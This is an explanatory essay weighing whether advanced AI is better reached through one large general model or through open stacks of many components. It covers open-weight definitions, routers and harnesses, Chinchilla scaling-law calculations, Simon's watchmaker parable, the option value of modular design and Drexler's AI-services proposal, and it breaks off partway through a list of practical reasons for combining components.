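# One large AI model or an open stack of many components: which is the better route to advanced AI

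## What is being compared

Most AI products are built on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and people can use for many tasks, such as translating a letter or repairing a computer program. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Some people expect this line of work to lead directly to advanced AI, in the form of one very large general-purpose model controlled by a few companies. Others expect or would prefer advanced AI to come from many models and tools that different parties build, publish and combine.

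The dispute mixes two questions. The first is whether a single model works better than several components joined together. The second is whether a few firms should control the models or everyone should. Critics of the present market often raise both. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects to today's models both because they are monolithic and because a few private firms develop them in secrecy. But the questions are separate, since a company can keep a system of many parts to itself or give away one enormous model. Many people can even build a single model together. In Marin, a project the paper describes, outside participants take part in the training, and their work ends up in one set of weights.

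### Weights and what comes with them

Control over a model depends largely on who holds its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. A model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of these numbers, in a file that can run to several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. The owner of a closed model keeps the file, and outsiders send requests through an app or a programming interface (an API). AI Central reports that when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, retired two of them from its API, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working. Firms running a downloaded model on their own machines faced no such deadline.

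An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. With efficient techniques, this takes hours on one high-end graphics processor. Users usually do not get the training data, the training code or the method, so they cannot check what the model learned from or rebuild it. An open-source model comes with the materials needed to do both.

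The usual reference for the stricter term is *The Open Source AI Definition* from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the definition of open-source software. Under it, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". The developer does not have to release the training data, but must describe all of them, including any it cannot share, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The description must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and must list which data others can obtain and where. In its answers to questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative explains that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its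 training data, so the data do not play the same role for a model as source code does for a program.

Even so, the best-known releases do not meet the Initiative's definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe the definition requires. (The ten points Mozilla prints beside this finding come from the older software definition, which has no such requirement.) Mozilla itself uses "open" to mean downloadable weights unless it states otherwise. Companies often use the term more loosely. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports the claim of a Beijing developer that had published weights, a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure. Those materials do not by themselves meet the Initiative's definition.

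Some models outside Mozilla's sixteen are fully documented. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, scores releases in its *Openness Index*. A release can earn up to 6 points for the weights and their licence, and up to 12 for data, method and the terms on which the developer shares them. The firm then rescales the total to 100. Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative and K2-V2 from the Institute of Foundation Models share first place with 16 of 18 points, or 89 after rescaling. They lose the other two points only because the licence on their data requires attribution. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 nano, both closed, each get 1 point, or 6 after rescaling.

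A model's openness also depends on the model it was built on. Many released models are adaptations of someone else's, so the European Open Source AI Index treats the data and weights of the base model separately from those of the version people use. It lists Tülu, another Allen Institute model, as built on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The Institute can publish everything it did to Llama and still be unable to publish Meta's training data. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the Open Source Initiative argues that when developers withhold data and code, their decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

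### The layers of the stack

The stack is the set of layers that make up an AI product. Chips are at the bottom. The cloud, which is rented computing in data centres, is above them, followed by the models. The next layer is orchestration, the software that connects models to one another and to everything else. Tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, are above that, and the application a person opens is at the top. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) places three kinds of software in the orchestration layer: frameworks for chaining calls to models, gateways that choose among models, and monitoring software that records each step so that developers can find faults. It defines a "compound system" as one that does a task with several interacting parts.

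Control can differ from layer to layer. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its GLM-5 model under a permissive licence but trained it entirely on chips from one company, Huawei. An open-source program can also run a closed model.

A router is a component that decides which model should handle a request. In the simplest kind, a language model reads the request and a short description of each candidate, then picks one. Feng and colleagues also use a trained router. They run every candidate on a set of practice questions, record which did best on each, and train another model to predict the best candidate from the question alone.

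A harness is ordinary software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls. Without one, a model asked to make a spreadsheet could only describe it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a harness named Stirrup, used in a test of office work called AA-Briefcase. Stirrup gives the model a Linux environment with no internet connection and a tool for running commands. The model issues a command, Stirrup executes it and returns the result, and the loop repeats for up to 500 turns. The loop ends early if the model calls a "finish" tool with a list of the files it has produced, or another tool for abandoning a task that cannot be done. Commands time out after twenty minutes.

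Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. Feng and colleagues wanted to combine 32 models that did not share an architecture. Some methods of combining models do arithmetic on their weights, which usually works only if the architectures match. So they used each model as the teacher for a separate copy of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and combined the 32 students. They acknowledge as a limitation that the result combines compressed imitations of the contributed models rather than the models themselves. Distillation requires only the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so it can also pass some of a closed model's ability to an open one.

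### Why a mixture of experts is one model

A mixture of experts counts as a single model here, despite a name that suggests a committee of specialists, because all its parts are trained together. It activates only some of those parts for each input. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or just under 4%, are active at a time, according to its model card. Yicai Global reports that the model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token (a word or a fragment of one).

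One developer trains these experts together and releases them as one set of weights, so a customer cannot swap one for a rival's. The model selects experts internally for each token, whereas a router of the kind described above chooses between finished models. Feng and colleagues class the design as modular, but they add that a single organisation develops all the modules, which is the important fact for their purposes.

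Counting experts as components would also make the architecture question nearly useless, because some of the largest single models in the world would then count as evidence for combining many parts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April 2026 that the three strongest open-weight models were all mixtures of experts with at least a trillion parameters.

### Four combinations

With those terms in place, the two questions give four combinations.

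| | One model | Many components |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Claude Opus 5.5 with a fallback model (Anthropic) |
| **Open** | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 32 models from academic contributors, combined by Feng and colleagues |

The two closed examples come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which ranks models on tasks from 44 occupations. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first under the label "Default Fallback", meaning that a second model backs it up on some requests. Gemini 4 Carbon has no such label. This is decent evidence that it is one model, but not proof, because outsiders cannot see what runs behind Google's API.

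Kimi K3 was closed at first. Moonshot AI promised in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), to release the full weights by July 27, 2026, and published them that day. Developers also move from open to closed models. Meta, long the company most associated with open weights, released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

The fourth example is a research prototype. Feng and colleagues wrote to 236 researchers around the world and received 61 models, each trained for its contributor's own purposes. They kept the 32 that scored best on a preliminary test and combined them using 14 methods. These 32 models average about 5 billion parameters. Some of the methods only route requests among the models. Others have the models revise their answers after reading one another's, and others merge the models' weights.

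### Products sold as one model

The division between the table's two columns is less sharp than it looks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) told customers that they no longer had to choose the right model for a task, but the system still contained several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and any explicit instruction, such as a request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included when users switched models by hand. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model.

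Developers could call the reasoning model directly through the API, so "GPT-5" could mean a routed system to one customer and a single model to another. OpenAI said at the time that it planned to merge these abilities into a single model soon, which suggests it saw the router as temporary.

Anthropic's fallback, by contrast, is for safety. When the company's safety checks flag a request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, an older model can answer instead. The API refused flagged requests by default, which left independent testers with an awkward choice. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a "pure" evaluation, which tries to measure Fable 5 alone, and a "practical" one, which includes refusals and fallbacks. Artificial Analysis (2026) allowed the fallback and reported that the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general Intelligence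 Index but only 2% of its occupational tasks. For the successor, Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the fallback produced about 4% of the text, which is not directly comparable with a share of tasks.

Eight of the top fifteen entries on the Artificial Analysis occupational ranking, all eight from Anthropic, now carry the fallback label. Strictly, their scores measure deployed systems, but they are still reasonable evidence about single models because the main model handles nearly all the work and the fallback is there for safety, not to raise the score.

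Every entry on that ranking, including Gemini 4 Carbon, uses a command line and a web browser through the Stirrup harness. Zaharia and colleagues count tools and repeated calls as components, so by their definition all the entries are compound systems. The architecture question is therefore how much of the ability comes from one model and how much from the other parts and their arrangement.

### Three senses of a better route

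One route to advanced AI can be better than another because it reaches higher capability, which is usually what people mean when they ask which approach is winning. In this sense, the better route produces models or systems that can do harder tasks, or do them sooner, and ownership matters only as far as it affects that. AI Central, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months, which counts against open weights on capability.

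Being near the frontier may matter very little if "better" means that more people can adapt AI to their own needs and more people earn income from it. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Those models could succeed without being anywhere near the frontier. Wide use does not guarantee income, though, since a free download may reach millions of people and earn its developer nothing.

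The remaining sense is arriving safely, without serious misuse, accidents or loss of control. This can conflict with both of the others. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as highly capable in biology and chemistry and switched on extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI could switch them on because it ran the model itself. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot add safeguards to the copies other people already have.

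## The case for one large general model

This case usually starts from the claim that, in the history of AI, methods that can use ever more computing power eventually beat systems built on researchers' own knowledge. The best-known statement of this claim is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Sutton begins with the falling price of computation. He argues that computing power changes little during a typical research project, so researchers get their quickest gains by adding what they know about the subject. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and a general method that can use it overtakes the hand-built one. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that for six decades a dollar has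 bought about 1.5 times as much computation each year as the year before, which compounds to nearly sixty times as much in ten years.

Sutton takes his evidence from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but modern networks learn what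 to look for and keep only a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton advises building in only "meta-methods", chiefly search and learning, and letting them find everything else. Supporters of a single large model think it comes closest to following this advice in practice. One network learns from broad data with little imposed structure, whereas a system with a separate planner, memory and fact-checker depends on its designers' theory of how thinking divides into parts.

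But Sutton compares learning with hand-coding, not one model with several, and the Go programs he praises combined a search procedure with a learned method of evaluating positions. A combination of models could also pass his test if the parts and the way they work together are learned. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop the company's reasoning models, works on groups of AI agents. In a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he complains that much of the research on such groups, past and present, relies on rules of thumb and ignores the bitter lesson. He says his own team takes a very different approach.

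Brown's complaint is also the best reply to the objection. Developers still decide how many models to use in many combinations, what each should do and how they exchange results. Sutton's lesson is a fair warning about those systems, but it is a weak argument against a combination that learns its own arrangement.

### The scaling law

Scaling laws add some of the quantities missing from Sutton's argument. They are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) want the field to change course, but in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* they identify these laws as the theoretical justification for concentrating on single models.

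The law most often used comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. It is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.
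- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model reads in training.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size. A sets how large this loss is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data, with B and β playing the same roles.

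The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less data.

Hoffmann and colleagues overturned earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. A 2020 scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more data. Kaplan's team had used the same training length and learning-rate schedule for every model. The learning rate controls how much each batch of data changes the weights, and developers normally lower it towards the end of training. Losses measured partway through a run are therefore higher than if the schedule had ended there, which made short training look worse than it was. Hoffmann's team matched the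 schedule to the length of each run and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on a wide range of tests. In the formula, limited size adds 0.05 to Gopher's prediction error and limited data adds 0.25, compared with 0.08 and 0.16 for Chinchilla. So the law supports putting a lot of compute into one training run, but not making the model as large as possible.

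### One model against ten

For Chinchilla the published constants give:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Now suppose that the developer divides the same compute equally among ten general models, all learning from the same mix of text. Each has a tenth of the budget. Cutting both size and data by the square root of ten leaves 22 billion parameters and 443 billion tokens, and the loss of each model becomes:

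L = 1.69 + 0.123 + 0.225 ≈ 2.04

Dividing the smaller budget in other ways barely helps, since the best division gives 2.03. A gap of 0.10 means the large model gives the correct next token a probability about 10% higher, on a geometric average.

However, the published constants contain errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them poorly. One cause was rounding. The original paper printed β as 0.28 instead of the fitted value of 0.2849, a difference that matters when the exponent applies to a hundred billion tokens. The other cause, which DeepMind's researchers confirmed, was that the fitting program had stopped too early. The faulty constants also implied using about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's other two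 methods gave about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658) remove that contradiction.

| Constants | One model | Each of ten models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.94 | 2.04 | 0.10 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 2.05 | 0.08 |

The single model keeps its lead, but the lead shrinks by about a fifth.

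Other researchers have mostly examined how to divide compute between model size and training data. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter still held. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found a bias in a popular shortcut that estimates the best model size without fitting the whole formula. They estimated that this bias would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million, in a training run as large as that of Meta's Llama 3 405B. Fitting the whole formula largely avoids the problem. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers who want a model that is cheap to run often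 train a smaller one on far more data.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula fits the runs behind it well, but predicts a new run less accurately the further its compute is from theirs. This matters for the worked example because Chinchilla is more than four times larger than the largest model used in the fit, so its loss in the table is an extrapolation. The direction of the result is more reliable than the second decimal place of the predicted loss.

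Returns to compute also diminish steeply. With the best split between model size and data, halving the part of the loss above E takes about 90 times the compute using the published constants, or about 50 times using the corrected ones. Brown similarly says that ordinary training alone would have become unaffordable before it produced superintelligence.

Supporters can point to the rapid growth of compute, which Genewein and colleagues put at about four times a year for the largest training runs over the past decade. At that rate, a ninetyfold increase takes a little over three years. Extra compute can also go to reasoning models, which use more of it on each question. Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, credits the progress since 2019 primarily to more data and compute, and presents reasoning as a further dimension to scale. Genewein and colleagues are more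 cautious. They consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range but note that simple ones have broken down. They also treat scaling and large groups of agents as separate routes that developers can follow at the same time.

### Why the example does not settle the case for specialists

All ten models in the example learn from the same broad text, which ten specialists would not do. The formula's constants hold only for the kind of data they were fitted to. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to C4, a collection of web pages, and obtained an E of about 1.87 and 0.35 for both exponents. It used these constants instead of DeepMind's in its calculations.

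Some kinds of text are also much easier to predict than others. On another measure of loss, bits per byte, Chinchilla scored 0.34 on code from GitHub and 1.11 on a set of mathematics problems. A code specialist could therefore have a loss well below 1.94 and still predict code less well than the general model. A fair comparison would test both on the same code, and the formula cannot predict which would do better.

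The amount of available data could decide whether a small specialist model does better than a large general one. GitHub code made up 4% of Chinchilla's training mix, so the model trained on about 56 billion tokens of it, or 13% of the collection. One of the ten smaller models, with its 443 billion tokens, could train on roughly the entire collection once, and the extra code might outweigh its smaller size. Specializing in Wikipedia would be much harder, because DeepMind's copy held only about 4 billion tokens. The same small model would have to go through it more than a hundred times, and Hoffmann and colleagues claim that their results carry over to other datasets only when a model trains on the data no more than once.

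The example also leaves out what ten models might do together. Singer and Garzino Demo object that attention to scaling laws has led the field to ask how to enlarge one model instead of whether to use a collection. The law has no term for a collection, so 2.04 is the loss of each model, not of the group. The group may do better if the developer runs all ten on every question and pools their answers. But the ten models have about 221 billion parameters in total, and running them all takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running Chinchilla. Choosing one model for each question takes less computation, but there is little to gain from choosing among ten generalists with similar losses.

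### Transfer between tasks

Supporters of the single model expect it to beat specialists even in the specialists' own fields, because all its training changes the same weights, so what it learns from one task can help it with another. For example, learning to find errors in proofs might also make it better at finding errors in contracts. A specialist contract model would miss that benefit, because its developers would not think to include mathematics in its training data.

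Brown came to this view after years of building specialised game-playing programs. In two-player Texas Hold'em poker, an opponent's two hidden cards can be any of 1,326 combinations, few enough for a program to consider them all. In the board game Stratego, a player has 40 hidden pieces, which can be arranged in too many ways for the poker methods to work. He says researchers could extend those methods a little, but that improving general reasoning is worth more. He expects that a general model will one day play the card game Magic: The Gathering at a superhuman level without special preparation.

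That is a forecast, and his evidence from existing products supports it only indirectly. Critics had argued that reinforcement learning improves language models only in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Brown replies that Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, does very well at a task with no simple test of success. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning works outside mathematics and coding, but it does not show how much training on those two subjects improved the product's reports. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare Deep Research with a version trained without mathematics and coding.

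Transfer is weaker for facts than for skills. Brown observes that a model without web access cannot work out a person's date of birth by reasoning for longer if it has not learned it. Hospitals and banks hold many facts that no public model has been trained on, which is an argument for specialisation. Brown answers that they should fine-tune a general model on their own data, which they can reuse when a better model arrives. On this account, most of the specialised model's ability still comes from the general model.

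### Information lost between components, and errors along a chain

When separately built components share a job, information can be lost as it passes from one to the next. Suppose one component transcribes a customer's phone call and another decides how to respond. The transcript leaves out the tone of voice, so the second component, however capable, cannot tell a contented "fine" from an angry one.

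Joint training can prevent this. When one network does the whole job, training compares its final output with the desired one and adjusts all the layers to reduce the difference. The early layers therefore learn to keep the information that later layers use. Developers who train the parts separately must decide in advance what information each part passes to the next.

Errors also compound along a chain. If a task has ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and one failure ruins the result, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10). With twenty steps, this falls to 36%. To complete ten steps 95% of the time, a system needs about 99.5% reliability at each step.

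Errors compound over ten steps whether one model does them all or ten models do one each. The single model has an advantage here only if it makes fewer mistakes per step or avoids steps that exist just to pass work between components.

The calculation also assumes the failures are independent and nothing catches them. Suppose a separate checker detects 80% of failed steps, never rejects a correct one, and allows one retry for each failure it detects, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time and all ten succeed about 89% of the time, so adding this component makes the chain more reliable.

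Second attempts are not always possible, though. Brown gives the example of a robot that breaks something and cannot undo it. He prefers to let the model check before it acts. A model that plays chess, for instance, could have a tool that tests whether a move is legal and decide when to use it. This design still has a separate checker, but the model controls it, and training can improve the model's judgement about when to check.

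### Outside software that moves into the model

Supporters also argue that much of the software around today's models is temporary. Developers add a component because the current model cannot do something, and the next model learns to do it.

Step-by-step reasoning is their best example. Before reasoning models existed, Brown says, developers put a lot of work into scaffolding, the software built around a model to extend what it can do. Their programs called models such as GPT-4o many times to get them to reason. A program might prompt the model for a plan, then for an answer to each part, and then for a critique of the result. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train models to do this kind of work themselves before answering. According to Brown, developers can now give a reasoning model the question alone, and the old scaffolding often makes the results worse.

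This works only if the model is already fairly capable. Brown doubts that reasoning training would have achieved much with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. If he is right, developers need a strong general model before training can replace the outside software.

Brown expects better models to make harnesses and routers unnecessary too, because OpenAI wants "a single unified model". He admits that he could be wrong about routers, and that there may be reasons to route requests between different companies' models. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two months after the interview, still had a router. Brown advises developers to use a router if it improves their product today, but not to spend six months building something that the next model may make useless.

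Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, holds much the same view. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* (2026), a set of notes on a podcast interview, reports his opinion that a more general model always beats a more specialised one in the end. According to the notes, he also says that scaffolding typically improves results by 10–20%, and that the next model release usually wipes out the gain. The figure is a rule of thumb from his experience, not an experimental result. Cherny therefore gives the model tools and lets it choose what order to use them in. In another interview, Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, he says that every part of Claude Code is less than six months old. This supports his claim that scaffolding goes out of date quickly, but it also means that Anthropic keeps writing more of it.

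Companies have commercial reasons to favor either approach. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models, so they benefit if customers believe the model matters most. Harrison Chase's company, LangChain, makes software for building agents. In Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, he credits better models with finally making agents work, but considers managing the information the model receives at each step just as fundamental.

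Brown's more recent remarks also complicate the prediction. Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, a summary of a 2026 talk, reports his view that current models have abilities nobody has yet explored. His example is GPT-5.5, which disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős when it had enough scaffolding and compute. Training may make last year's scaffolding unnecessary while researchers build new scaffolding for the hardest problems, in which case some outside software would always be in use, even though each piece would be temporary.

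*Language Models will be Scaffolds* (Zhang, 2026) predicts the opposite, that what users call a language model will soon be a scaffold with a network inside. Alex Zhang, a doctoral researcher, agrees that improving the neural network was the right approach for years after 2017, but he thinks today's networks can do much more than people get from them. His Recursive Language Model places a network in a programming session where it can call itself on parts of a long problem. Because the scaffold is not specific to any task and developers can train the model to use it, the design avoids most of what Sutton criticises.

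The labs' side can claim Recursive Language Models too. Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect, which builds reinforcement learning tools, discuss them in Sequoia Capital's interview *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. The interview's summary uses them as an example of how models will learn to manage their own information without hand-made scaffolding. Zhang calls the result a scaffold, while Brown and Hagemann call it something the model has learned, but both describe a network that calls itself. Such a system has many parts but can still run on a single set of weights from one developer.

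## The case for many specialised components

The main argument for building AI from separate parts is that people can build and improve a complicated thing faster if they can work on its parts one at a time. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, explained why in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora.

The watchmakers Tempus and Hora both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora puts together groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger unit, and joins ten of those units into a watch. This takes 111 small assemblies, each of which holds together once finished, so an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

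Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts about 44 times in a million attempts, while Hora finishes a group of ten about nine times in ten. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch, but his shortcut overstates the gap. Tempus has to place about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of about 2,000. Simon warned against taking his number seriously when he applied the story to biological evolution. He wanted to show that complex things appear much sooner if there are stable forms along the way.

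*Chapter 8*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, includes Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries whole combinations needs about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. A developer who can test a search tool separately from the model that writes the answer gets similar feedback, because they can check whether one part works before the whole system does.

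Both advantages depend on the system being what Simon calls nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. The work of an AI system may not divide this way, as shown by the phone transcript that loses the caller's tone of voice.

The two men's watches are also equally good. Simon's argument is about the speed of development, and it gives no reason to expect the finished product to perform better if it is modular. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (2004) reports a rule from the product design literature that designers favour modules when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance.

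### What a replaceable part is worth

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, of Harvard Business School, put a value on this flexibility in their book *Design Rules* (2000). Their later paper *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (2002) summarises the approach. Designers first agree on "design rules" that every part must obey. Every other decision affects only the module it is made in. In an AI product, a rule might require the search tool to accept a question as text and return a list of passages. Anyone could then replace the tool without changing the rest of the product.

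Baldwin and Clark treat the chance to replace a module like a financial option, a right that the holder need not use. A developer who tries a new version can keep the old one if the new one is worse. A failed experiment therefore wastes only the resources spent on it, and greater uncertainty about the result makes the option more valuable.

Their best-known result is that splitting a design into j modules multiplies the value of experimenting by √j. It needs these assumptions:

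- A new version of the whole design is worth X more than the old one, where X follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
- The j modules are equally important, and their values add up to the value of the whole.
- The success of a new module does not depend on the success of any other.
- Splitting leaves the total variance unchanged, so each module has variance σ²/j and standard deviation σ/√j.
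- The developer tries one new version of each module and can keep the old version at no cost.

With an undivided design, the developer gains X when it is positive and nothing otherwise. The average gain is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. With j modules, each brings an average gain of 0.4σ/√j, and adding them up gives:

V(j) = j × 0.4σ/√j = √j × 0.4σ

If σ, the standard deviation of a redesign's value, is 100, redesigning the whole system is worth 40 on average. With four modules, each redesign has a standard deviation of 50 and an average gain of 20, for a total of 80. The total is higher because the developer can accept or reject each module's redesign separately. A redesign of the whole may improve three parts and spoil the fourth, and the developer has to take or leave all four. With modules, the developer can keep the three improvements and the old version of the fourth.

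Trying more versions of each module increases this gain. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* (2002), Clark and Baldwin write Q(k) for the expected value of the best of k parallel attempts. With two attempts at each module and the old version still available, the best version is worth about 0.68 standard deviations, compared with 0.4 for one attempt, and the four modules together are worth about 136.

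These figures leave out the cost of making the parts fit together. In *Valuing modularity as a real option*, Gamba and Fusari (2009) subtract the cost of working out the design rules, which usually rises with the number of modules. If each of the four modules adds a cost of 10, the net value falls from 80 to 40, the same as for the undivided design, which needs no such rules.

Independence between modules matters just as much. If the results for any two modules have a correlation of 0.5, four modules multiply the value by 1.26 instead of 2. In *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*, Cai and Sullivan also found that the model leaves out ripple effects, where replacing one part forces changes elsewhere. They call this a potentially serious oversight. AI developers know these effects well. Noam Brown, for example, complains that scaffolding written for older AI models often makes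 reasoning models worse, so replacing the AI model can force changes to the scaffolding.

Designers can also divide a system too finely. In the simulations in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, too much integration slowed improvement and could lock designers into a poor design early, but too much division left them cycling through designs without improvement. So the square root is better evidence that some division helps than that more division always helps more.

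*Design Rules* also connects this value to control. In a passage that Mark Nottingham quotes, Baldwin and Clark distinguish systems that a few agents direct from systems that many independent agents change, and describe how modules let people and firms mix and match designs. A company that owns every part and lets nobody replace them can run only its own experiments.

### Services instead of a single agent

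Simon and the Harvard authors wrote about products in general, and the engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler points out that AI research is a collection of tasks, such as gathering data, designing models and testing them. As AI systems take over more of these tasks, AI can improve faster and faster without any one system rewriting itself. Many earlier writers had pictured superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals that improves itself by rewriting its own code.

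Eric Drexler uses the term Comprehensive AI Services for a collection of specialised AI services that can develop new ones. For example, if people need a translator for a language that no existing system handles, some services collect texts, others train a model, and others check its output. The translator can only translate, but the collection is general because it can develop whatever service people need next. The services can produce agents, but progress does not depend on them.

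One objection is that somebody will build the general agent anyway because it would be profitable. A firm that buys separate services still has to plan the work, pass results from one service to the next and decide what to do when something fails. An agent that did all this would save time and wages, and firms without one could lose business to competitors that had it.

Drexler argues that a general agent would offer no compelling value beyond what services already provide, and that competition gives firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. He concedes that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build. His argument is fairly convincing for a company's strategy but less so for the hundreds of small decisions within a long job, many of which Claude Code already leaves to the model. However, Claude Code works on tasks that a person has set, which is close to what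 Drexler means by an agent that provides a service.

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but after GPT-4 he acknowledged that one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, and he accepted that language models weakened this argument considerably, though not decisively. He still thought general agents were less valuable than people assume, but he now considered their development likely.

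Only the division into roles remains of Drexler's proposal. Developers can use fine-tuning and prompts to give the same general model a narrow job, such as proposing a plan or criticising one, and he thinks generality helps with this kind of specialisation. His later position therefore supports systems of many parts without requiring many different models, and every role could use one developer's weights.

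### Four reasons from people who build the systems

Zaharia and colleagues make a more practical case, based on products and research from 2023 and early 2024. They give four reasons for developers to combine components even while models keep improving.

Some tasks are easier to improve through system design than through training. In one hypothetical example, the best model solves 30% of coding-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. Sampling many answers and testing each one might raise it to 80%. These numbers are plausible. If every attempt had an independent 30% chance of being right, at least one of five would be right 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5), and a good test would find it. Real attempts are less independent, because a model may fail the same problem every time. AlphaCode 2, a Google system, generated up to a million programs for a problem before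 filtering them.

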